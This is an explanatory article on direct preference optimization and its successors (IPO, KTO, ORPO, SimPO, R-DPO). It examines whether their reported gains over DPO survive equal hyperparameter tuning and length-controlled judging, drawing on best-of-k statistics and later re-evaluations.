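# Do DPO's successors still beat it under equal tuning and length control?

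## What are DPO's successors, and what did they claim?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers use it late in building a chat model, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions. It needs only a dataset in which someone has marked the better of two answers to each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. DPO spread quickly, and less than a year later *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reported that nine of the top ten models on a public leaderboard of open models had used DPO somewhere in their training.

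Researchers began publishing modified versions of DPO almost immediately, usually with a table in which the new method beat DPO by a few points. They still do, and a recent example is *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which adds a risk score for individual tokens. Most of these methods leave the data alone and change the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

### From preference pairs to a single loss

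A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That product is tiny, so people work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is a negative number such as −120. Longer answers add more negative terms to the sum, so they tend to have lower log-probabilities.

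Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers by raising their log-probability. Preference training then teaches it to contrast answers using preference pairs, each of which is a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. These pairs are comparatively easy to collect because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

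Before DPO, the usual way to train a language model on human preference data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes two steps after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). First, engineers train a reward model, a separate network that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Second, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that score well. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, grows as the language model departs from the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. Without this penalty, the language model can drift toward text that the reward model scores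 unreliably.

This reinforcement learning problem has an exact solution on paper. For a given reward, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Nobody can afford to compute that sum, which made the solution look useless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around so that it expresses the reward through the model:

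$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big),\qquad \Delta_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

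Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The log-ratio $\Delta_w$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. Training doesn't require fitting a reward model or generating answers from the language model.

In an invented example, β is 0.1, the chosen answer has 80 tokens and the rejected answer has 70. The chosen answer's log-probability is −125 under the reference model and −120 under the model in training, an increase of 5. The rejected answer's is −95 under the reference model and −98 under the model in training, a decrease of 3. The gap between the two changes is 8. Multiplying it by β gives 0.8, so the DPO loss is −ln σ(0.8), or about 0.37. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is about 0.69.

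The loss never reaches zero. A gap of 80 would reduce it to 0.0003, and training would still widen the gap. The model in the example gives the rejected answer the higher log-probability, −98 against −120, even though the pair already counts as correctly ordered under DPO. Setting β to 0.5 would turn the same gap of 8 into a loss of 0.02, so the model would learn little more from the pair and stay near its reference, whereas a small β lets it move further away.

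Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. They reported that DPO beat RLHF at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue. They also claimed that DPO needs no significant hyperparameter tuning, such as a long search over β and the learning rate.

### What each variant changes

An early complaint concerned DPO's loss, which never reaches zero. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) considered an answer that raters always prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward. The best model then gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer restrains it. Small samples often produce this case.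 If 80% of people would prefer one answer but the dataset holds only a few votes on it, those votes may well be unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem because reward models underfit in practice and never reach infinite scores.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithm and σ with a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

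The two log-ratios are the same as in the DPO loss, and τ serves the same purpose as β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the result as a regression in which the best model keeps a constant margin over the reference model. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The gap of 8 in the example gives a loss of (8 − 5)² = 9, so IPO would reduce the gap, whereas DPO would increase it further.

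Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers labeled "good" or "bad" instead of from pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *KTO* because preference data are scarce and expensive compared with such labels. The method draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO takes the same log-ratio as DPO, subtracts an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall from its reference model, and passes the result through σ. The estimate serves as the reference point, and good answers should score above it and bad ones below it. KTO is a pointwise method because its loss scores each answer separately, while DPO and IPO are pairwise. Because σ flattens at both ends, answers with extreme scores hardly change the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues count that as protection against mislabeled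 data, but they concede that KTO may also ignore hard examples that it needs.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, objected to the number of stages in DPO. DPO calls for an SFT run first, and then a second copy of the model as a reference during training. They also found that when they trained a small model with SFT on chosen answers only, the log-probability of the rejected answers rose too, because nothing in the SFT loss penalizes them. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) keeps the SFT loss and adds a mild penalty that compares the odds of the two answers, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a per-token average probability. It combines SFT and preference training in one run from the pretrained model, with no reference model and half as many forward passes per batch as DPO.

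Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also removes the reference model, for a different reason. When a trained model writes an answer it follows its own probabilities, and the reference model takes no part. In the example above, the model gives the chosen answer an average log-probability of −120/80 = −1.5 per token and the rejected answer −98/70 = −1.4. It still leans toward the rejected answer, while DPO's loss treats the pair as nearly settled. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that among the training pairs that a DPO model ordered correctly by its own reward, almost half had this defect. They made the average log-probability itself the reward:

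$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Dividing by $|y|$, the number of tokens, normalizes the reward for length. If the reward were the plain sum, a long chosen answer would tend to score lower than a short rejected one, and the model would have to inflate the probability of long text to rank it higher. SimPO also adds a target margin γ, the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's, so a narrow lead still produces a substantial loss. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the example pair gives −3.0 + 2.8 − 1 = −1.2 inside σ and a loss of 1.46, so training continues to raise the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected answer's.

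β has the same name here and a different scale. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, whereas Park and colleagues ran DPO at 0.05 to 0.5. An average over tokens is a far smaller number than a sum over them, so a sensible setting for one method is useless for the other.

Park and colleagues tried to reduce verbosity. In their two datasets, the chosen answers are barely longer than the rejected ones, at about 80 tokens against 76 in dialogue and 38 against 35 in summarization, yet their DPO models wrote answers about twice as long. Their length-regularized version, which later papers call R-DPO, adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to DPO's own terms inside σ. When the chosen answer is longer, this raises the value inside σ, so the pair contributes less to training. A pair with a shorter chosen answer contributes more. In the example, α = 0.01 turns 0.8 into 0.9.

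DPO has other successors besides these five. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) also compares noise contrastive alignment (NCA), calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO), anchored preference optimization (APO-Zero) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), all of which are pointwise.

### Judges and benchmarks

A falling loss does not show whether the trained model writes better answers, and human comparisons are slow, so most of these papers rely on a judge, a strong language model that reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The raw win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving prompts, the same judge, and an older GPT-4 as the opponent.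 Each benchmark compares DPO and its rival with the same fixed opponent rather than with each other, so a "gain of 5 points" means that one of them won, say, 25% of its comparisons and the other 20%. Because judges tend to favor long answers, AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates the win rate if both models' answers were equally long. The version of Arena-Hard that Meng and colleagues used has no such correction.

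### The headline claims

Meng and colleagues report in their abstract that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups each. In the Base setup, they ran the SFT stage themselves on public data. In the Instruct setup, they started from a finished chat model and built the preference pairs from its own answers, which another model had ranked. The table gives their win rates in percent, and the gains are the differences between those rates.

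| Setup | DPO, LC | SimPO, LC | Gain | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 1.2 |

SimPO leads in every setting, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are already length-controlled. But the "up to" figures are maximums, and the lead varies considerably, especially on Arena-Hard, where it nearly vanishes with the strongest starting model. Scores also depend much more on the starting model and data than on the loss, with DPO's alone ranging from 15.1% to 40.3%.

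Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's two new ingredients, length normalization and the margin γ, separately. In the Mistral Base setup, removing length normalization lowered SimPO's score from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO, and the model produced long, repetitive text. With length normalization but γ set to zero, SimPO scored 16.8%, so most of its advantage over DPO there depended on the margin. They also reported that SimPO used about 20% less run time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. Their most impressive result, a 72.4% LC win rate for a model built on Gemma 2 9B, is harder to credit to the loss because they also used a stronger reward model to rank that model's training answers.

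Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO, another variant, matches or exceeds DPO in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Their most striking result was on GSM8K, a set of math problems, where replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. In judged win rates, however, the two methods were about level after an SFT stage. KTO clearly led only when both methods skipped SFT, and only in the Llama models; in the Pythia models there was no significant difference.

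Hong and colleagues reported a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.20% for Mistral 7B trained with ORPO, against 10.99% for Zephyr β, which was trained from the same base model with SFT and DPO. They trained that ORPO model on a cleaned copy of the preference data; with the ordinary copy, ORPO scored 11.33%, about a third of a point above Zephyr β. They also compared ORPO and DPO on smaller models, using a trained reward model as the judge. On a dialogue dataset, ORPO's win rate over DPO rose with model size, from 41.7% at 125 million parameters to 70.9% at 1.3 billion.

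Park and colleagues claimed that R-DPO's win rates were up to 20% higher than DPO's "when controlling for length". At the same β, adding the length penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. But models trained with a small β usually give long answers, and the penalty made those answers as short as a large-β model's while winning more often. The gain is therefore over DPO at equal length, and the best DPO run with no length limit may score just as well with a judge that tolerates padding. Azar and colleagues made the narrowest claim. They showed IPO's advantage on simple bandit problems, which have only a handful of possible actions, and ran no chat benchmark.

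These results are hard to reconcile. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, who say they tuned every baseline thoroughly, IPO, KTO and ORPO all trail DPO on LC win rate in all four setups. R-DPO beats DPO in three of them, by at most 2.3 points. Either DPO was too weak in at least one of the comparisons, or KTO and ORPO were.

Unequal tuning is one plausible cause. Hong and colleagues trained their own DPO baselines on two larger models. One scored 0.78% on AlpacaEval 2, and the other produced output that they could not evaluate. They took this as support for ORPO, but it could as easily mean that their DPO runs used poor settings, given what Zephyr β achieved with DPO on a 7B model. Using identical settings for every method does not solve the problem either. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate throughout to keep the comparison like-for-like, but they also found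 that KTO does best at a rate 2 to 10 times higher, so their choice probably held KTO back. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that, once every method has been tuned, all of them "perform similarly or worse than DPO".

Answer length raises a separate doubt that better tuning would not remove. Meng and colleagues' baselines included CPO, a variant that uses an answer's plain log-probability as the reward and adds an SFT term. Its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. In the Mistral Instruct setup, CPO beat DPO by 22.6% to 16.3% on Arena-Hard and by 28.8% to 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate. But on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, computed from the same answers, CPO lost to DPO by 23.8% to 26.8%.

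## How can unequal tuning create an apparent gain?

Suppose two methods are equally good. If researchers train the older one with 5 settings and the newer one with 24, then publish the best score of each, the newer method will usually score higher.

These counts come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which compared DPO with SimPO over wide ranges of settings. For DPO, the researchers tried five values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. SimPO has a second coefficient, the margin γ, so they combined four values of β with six of γ, for 24 combinations. They used the same learning rates and numbers of epochs (passes over the training data) for both methods. They wanted to see how strongly each method depends on its settings, so they reported the whole spread of results. Comparing only the two best scores could have favored SimPO because its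 best score would have been picked from more combinations.

### The best of k runs

If nothing distinguishes the two methods, each of the 29 combinations has the same chance of producing the top score. SimPO has 24 of them, so the top score is SimPO's with probability 24/29, or 83%.

How far ahead depends on how much the scores vary. In the simplest model, every score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a draw lands less than x standard deviations above the mean. All k draws land below that level with probability Φ(x)^k, which shrinks as k grows, so the highest draw tends to lie further up. Its expected distance above the mean, in standard deviations, is

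$$c_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. The integral gives these values:

| Runs (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.23 |

If DPO had 5 draws and SimPO had 24, SimPO's best run would beat DPO's by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, even if SimPO were no better. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that lead would be 1.6 points. For comparison, R-DPO's largest length-controlled gain over DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments was 2.3 points.

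Some of those 1.6 points would come from better settings, which a wider search is more likely to find. Suppose that the settings' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and that chance in training and judging adds variation with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Together they give the example's standard deviation of 2 points (variances add, and 1.6² + 1.2² = 2²). About 1.0 of the 1.6 points then comes from better settings and 0.6 from luck. The part due to luck disappears when someone repeats the winning run and tests it on new prompts. The part due to better settings remains, so it is harder to recognize as a result of unequal tuning, but DPO might have gained as much from a wider search.

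Real searches differ from this model, mostly in ways that shrink the advantage. SimPO with γ = 1.2 is almost the same method as SimPO with γ = 1.4, so 24 combinations behave like a smaller number of independent draws. If both methods were also tuned over the same ten combinations of learning rate and epochs, the counts would be 50 and 240, and the expected advantage would fall to just under 0.6 standard deviations. The two methods' scores may also vary by different amounts. DPO's best of 5 would match SimPO's best of 24 on average if DPO's scores had the same mean and about 1.7 times the spread, and Ahrabian and colleagues found DPO more sensitive to its settings.

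The model accounts for the number of runs but not which settings they test, so its estimate can err in either direction. Three well-placed values of β are more useful than 24 combinations in a region where the method fails, so matching the number of runs doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Adding 19 more values of β between 0.01 and 0.5 would bring DPO up to 24 runs, but most of them would give nearly the same results as neighboring values.

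### Defaults, borrowed settings and test data

Ahrabian and colleagues say that researchers commonly tune a new method and compare it with a baseline left at default settings. In the idealized model, comparing the best of 24 runs with a single baseline run gives the new method an average advantage of 1.95 standard deviations. The real advantage can be larger, because default settings chosen for one model and dataset may work poorly on others. The original claim that DPO needs no significant tuning may have encouraged researchers to leave it untuned.

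Copying β from one method to another can also create an apparent gain. For a given β, the gradient from a preference pair scales with σ(−z), where z is the value inside σ in the loss. This factor is 0.5 when z is zero and shrinks as z grows. In the earlier example, with a gap of 8 and β = 0.1, z is 0.8 and the factor is still 0.31. With SimPO's β of 2, the factor would have dropped to 0.02 by the time the gap reached 2, so DPO would hardly move from its reference model and would seem to do very little.

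Copying DPO's β to a length-normalized method causes a different failure. Ahrabian and colleagues also tested LN-DPO, which divides each of DPO's log-ratios by the answer's number of tokens. The gap of 8 becomes 5/80 + 3/70, or about 0.1. With DPO's β of 0.1, z is then 0.01 and the pull is 0.497, close to its starting value of 0.5. Pairs that the model has learned therefore get almost the same pull as pairs that it still gets wrong.

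Even closely related methods may need different values of β. Ahrabian and colleagues first used SimPO's range of β for LN-DPO, then found that lower values worked better. For SimPO, they recommend a β of 1.0 or 1.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommended 2.0 to 2.5. Ahrabian and colleagues suspect that the average length of the training answers explains the difference. A published β is therefore a starting point for a search, even for someone using the same method on new data.

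Researchers can also choose settings on the test benchmark itself. If they pick the run with the highest AlpacaEval 2 score and report that score, it includes whatever luck helped that run on those 805 prompts. This inflation roughly cancels when both methods get equal searches, but it favors a method that gets more runs. Choosing settings on separate validation prompts and running the benchmark once at the end removes this luck from the reported score, though a method that had a wider search still keeps the better settings it found.

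### Earlier cases

Other fields had run into the same problem years before DPO. In the 2010s, researchers proposed many new losses for generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn through a contest between two networks. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues (2018) gave several of these losses large tuning searches and found that most could reach similar scores and none consistently beat the original GAN loss. The parallel with DPO's variants is close, although a result about image generators can't settle a question about language models. In language processing, Dodge and colleagues' *Show Your Work* (2019) estimated how much computation had gone into published results. In one case the baselines had received too small a budget, and in another the researchers had not reported about 18 GPU-days of search.

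### How Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. After preliminary runs, they fixed the batch size at 128 and training at one epoch for every method. They then searched four learning rates per method, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, along with each method's own coefficients. The last column of the table assumes that they tried every combination.

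| Method | Coefficients searched | Combinations | With four learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 values of β | 3 | 12 |
| KTO | 3 values of β | 3 | 12 |
| IPO | 4 values of τ | 4 | 16 |
| ORPO | 4 weights for its penalty | 4 | 16 |
| R-DPO | 3 values of β, 4 of α | 12 | 48 |
| SimPO | 2 values of β, 6 of γ | 12 | 48 |

This is much better than leaving DPO at its defaults, but SimPO still had four times as many runs. In the idealized model, the extra runs give SimPO an advantage of 0.6 standard deviations. It would beat an equally good DPO 80% of the time, and would win in all four of the paper's setups 41% of the time. Four wins out of four are therefore weak evidence on their own that SimPO is better.

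The comparison with R-DPO is more favorable to SimPO, because R-DPO had just as many runs. SimPO had 48 of the 108 runs across DPO, R-DPO and SimPO, so if the three methods were equally good, it would finish first in all four setups only about 4% of the time. It did finish first in all four, with an LC win rate at least 3.6 points above the best baseline's each time, and the size of the search probably doesn't explain all of that. However, R-DPO's grid may have covered the wrong values. Its smallest α, 0.05, shifts the value inside σ by 5 when the answers differ by 100 tokens, whereas DPO's terms contributed 0.8 in the running example.

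SimPO's extra runs come from γ, so another check is to set γ to zero, which leaves SimPO with a single coefficient, like DPO. That removed most of its lead in Mistral Base, but in Mistral Instruct SimPO still scored 30.9% against DPO's 26.8%, which preserves 4.1 points of the 5.3-point lead. The search over γ could thus account for most of the lead in one setup and for little of it in the other. (γ is a real part of the method, and a user is free to tune it too, at the price of more runs.)

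Meng and colleagues later tried adding a margin to DPO. It made no difference in Mistral Base and lowered the LC win rate in Mistral Instruct from 26.8% to 23.0%. They took this as a sign that DPO doesn't benefit from a margin. But DPO with a margin of zero is plain DPO, so a search that included very small margins should have found a score close to 26.8%. The drop suggests that they tried only a few values, which isn't enough to show that no margin helps.

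DPO's own grid may also have stopped too low. Its largest β was 0.1, while Ahrabian and colleagues went up to 0.5. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β can improve Mistral Base's AlpacaEval 2 score, and they suggest that staying close to a weak reference model does little good. By the same reasoning, a strong starting model such as Llama 3 Instruct might need a larger β than any they tried for DPO.

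They report each method's best performance and name no separate data for choosing the settings, so they may have chosen them on the benchmarks. One decision favored DPO. For Llama 3 Base, they used the DPO model to find the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated answers are, and then applied that temperature to every method.

### What changed in later versions

Meng and colleagues extended their comparison twice in 2024 but did not change DPO's scores in the four original setups, so the headline gains still depend on the first round of tuning.

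In July, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 Instruct comparison with training answers ranked by a stronger reward model. They ran SimPO with β = 10 and γ = 3, far outside the grid in the table above, and they list no new settings for DPO. SimPO's lead in LC win rate grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points, at 53.7% against 48.2%. Its 2.6-point lead in raw win rate disappeared, with both methods at 47.5%, so its whole AlpacaEval 2 lead in this round comes from the correction for length. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 1.3 points, and IPO scored slightly higher than either. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that differences between methods shrink when the starting model and the data are good. If DPO kept its old settings, some of SimPO's LC lead may also come from using a better β, but the published results are not enough to tell how much.

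In September they published results for the same SimPO model trained at other learning rates, after users complained that it had become worse at math and general knowledge.

| SimPO's learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, LC (%) | GSM8K math problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 |

Changing only the learning rate moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 15 points, more than twice SimPO's largest reported gain over DPO. Someone who had stopped tuning at $5\times10^{-7}$ would have reported that SimPO loses to DPO, 44.6% to 48.2%. The table also shows that choosing settings by a chat benchmark can reduce math accuracy. The starting model solved 78.5% of the math problems, and the run with the best chat score was 21 percentage points lower.

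The September update also covers Gemma 2 9B, with three SimPO runs and one DPO run. On Arena-Hard, the SimPO runs scored 58.3%, 59.1% and 58.3%, and DPO scored 58.9%. The best SimPO run beats DPO by 0.2 points and the other two trail it by 0.6, so even this small best-of-k effect determines which method wins. The choice of run matters much less on AlpacaEval 2, where even the worst SimPO run scored 71.0%, compared with 67.8% for DPO. SimPO's lead there was 3.9 points on average and 4.6 for its best run. DPO's single result might itself be the best of several runs, in which case comparing it with SimPO's average understates SimPO's lead.

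### Comparing methods at a fixed budget

One way to avoid this problem is to replace the comparison of best scores with a comparison of curves. *Show Your Work* recommends plotting the expected validation score of the best of n models against n, which shows how good a model a user should expect after n training runs.

A single score isn't enough to compare two methods. Suppose method A scores 20% with every setting, while method B scores 25% with one setting in ten and 15% with the rest. A table of best scores would show only that B wins by 5 points. After n random tries, B's expected best score, in percent, is 15 + 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 16% after one try and first passes 20% at the seventh. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who can try at most six settings, and B is better with a larger tuning budget.

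SimPO's three learning rates on Llama 3 provide a small real example. If a user is equally likely to try any of them, one run has an expected score of 45.7%, the average of the three. Two different runs have an expected best score of 50.7%, because two of the three possible pairs include the 53.7% run and the best score in the other pair is 44.6%. Running all three gives 53.7%. DPO's 48.2% lies between the values for one run and two. But DPO's score may also come from a search, so a fair comparison would need its expected best score for each number of runs, and Meng and colleagues published only its best result.

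The method used to estimate the curve can bias it. If the calculation draws three scores at random from this list and allows repeats, it will sometimes miss the best run, and the estimate for n = 3 will be 50.8% instead of 53.7%. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that the estimator in *Show Your Work* is biased and tends to give low estimates, and they derived an unbiased alternative. The bias matters most when n is close to the number of runs the researchers made, as it would be in a comparison of peaks.

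A curve also depends on the ranges the settings are drawn from. If the developers of a new method have already spent months finding out where it works, a grid confined to that region will make the method look easy to tune, and the budget won't include the earlier runs. It matters too whether the budget is counted in runs or hours. SimPO runs are about 20% shorter, so twelve of them fit in the time needed for ten DPO runs.

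Ahrabian and colleagues argue for much the same approach because few users can run a broad search. In their experiments, SimPO had both a higher average across settings and a higher peak than DPO. SimPO's larger number of combinations can't explain its higher average, because more draws from the same distribution raise the expected maximum but don't change the expected mean. The choice of ranges still could, because DPO's average includes every value of β they tried, and they found that DPO did better at the low end of that range.

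## What remains when every method gets the same search?

Researchers can remove unequal tuning by retraining the competing methods in one pipeline and giving each a similar search. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with eight methods, using about 651 GPU-days. The first version of their paper, from February 2025, reported results for two Llama models. The ICML 2026 version also includes Mistral and Qwen models.

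### One pipeline for eight methods

The study compared four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise methods (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). It did not include KTO or R-DPO. The methods also differ in how they turn an answer's probability into a score. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's average probability per token. The others use DPO's log-ratio to the reference model, except SimPO, which leaves the reference out.

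For the chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained each base model for one epoch on about 208,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. Every method then started from the resulting SFT model and trained for one epoch on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues had used the same two datasets in their Base setups, so the results are directly relevant to SimPO's original claims.

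The plan was to try at least six values of β and four learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ for each method. The range of β varied by method, such as 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 to 5 for SimPO. In practice the searches were not quite equal. The Llama searches omitted the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because scores were already falling as the rate decreased. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SimPO search used a single learning rate, with γ fixed at half of β. Multiplying out the grids for that model gives 7 runs for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA.

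### ORPO and ASFT with a separate SFT stage

ORPO and ASFT did not fit this pipeline in their published form. Both train in a single run from the pretrained model, with a loss that adds an SFT term to a preference term, and neither scales its scores by a β. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term, put an SFT stage in front, and multiplied the log-odds $o$ by β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,o_w-\beta\,o_l\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,o_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta\,o_l)$$

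With β = 1, these are the original preference terms, and both already contain an SFT loss. Because $\sigma(o)=p$, the ASFT term equals $-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$, and its first part is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over tokens. The ORPO term is the same expression plus a correction.

To test the change, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in both stages. Moving SFT into its own stage raised ORPO's LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. DPO scored 23.4%. The extra SFT training alone can't explain these gains, because ORPO scored only 13.4% and ASFT 11.4% when they started from the SFT model but kept the SFT term in the loss. A larger search can't explain them either, because the versions with SFT moved out of the loss were tuned over three learning rates, while the original single-stage versions had 24 combinations of settings.

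In the main 8B experiment, tuning β added a further 3.46 points to ORPO's LC win rate and 8.27 to ASFT's, compared with β = 1 at the best learning rate for that value. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives ORPO 24.8% without β tuning, two points below DPO's 26.8%. With tuning, ORPO scored 28.3% and finished 1.4 points ahead of DPO. ASFT would have scored 12.6% without β tuning, not much better than the 10.3% of the SFT model it started from. On a summarization task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87%.

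So variants can suffer from poor tuning as much as DPO can. This may partly explain why ORPO trailed DPO in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, who tuned the weight of ORPO's penalty but had no β to tune. The separated ORPO still needs no reference model, but unlike the published version, it can't be trained in a single run, which was one of the method's main attractions.

### Results by task and model

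The summarization task used Llama 3.2 3B and Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts. The SFT model won 35.6% of these comparisons. Seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT won 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise method, came first. Scores this close to the maximum would hide most differences between the methods, so the near-tie is weak evidence that they are equally good.

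Scores had more room to improve on the chat benchmarks. The table shows each method's best result, in percent, and the number of runs in its 8B search.

| Method | Loss | Runs, 8B | LC, 3B | LC, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
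| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

With the 3B model, all eight methods roughly doubled the SFT model's LC win rate and finished within 1.1 points of one another. DPO came first, but the intervals overlap. With the 8B model, the four pairwise methods finished within 1.5 points of one another, and the lowest of them was 3.6 points above the best pointwise method.

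The 8B scores don't fully support the claim that every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. DPO had the lowest LC win rate and the lowest Arena-Hard score of the four pairwise methods. SimPO beat it by 0.8 points on LC and by 2.5 on Arena-Hard. "Similar" is a fair word for these leads, given an uncertainty of about 0.8 points on each LC score and nearly 2 on each Arena-Hard score, but the small differences favor the variants. (ORPO's lead over DPO was larger, at 4.9 points, on the raw win rate.)

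The closest comparison with SimPO's headline result uses Mistral 7B. With this base model and these datasets, Meng and colleagues had reported an LC win rate of 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 23.1% for SimPO and found that IPO scored highest, at 24.5%, and that every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. DPO, which is pairwise, must therefore have scored more than the 22.5% of Cal-DPO, which is pointwise, and no more than IPO's 24.5%. SimPO's lead over DPO was thus at most 0.6 points, compared with 6.4 in the original paper. The lead shrank because DPO's score rose by at least 7 points while SimPO's rose by only 1.6.

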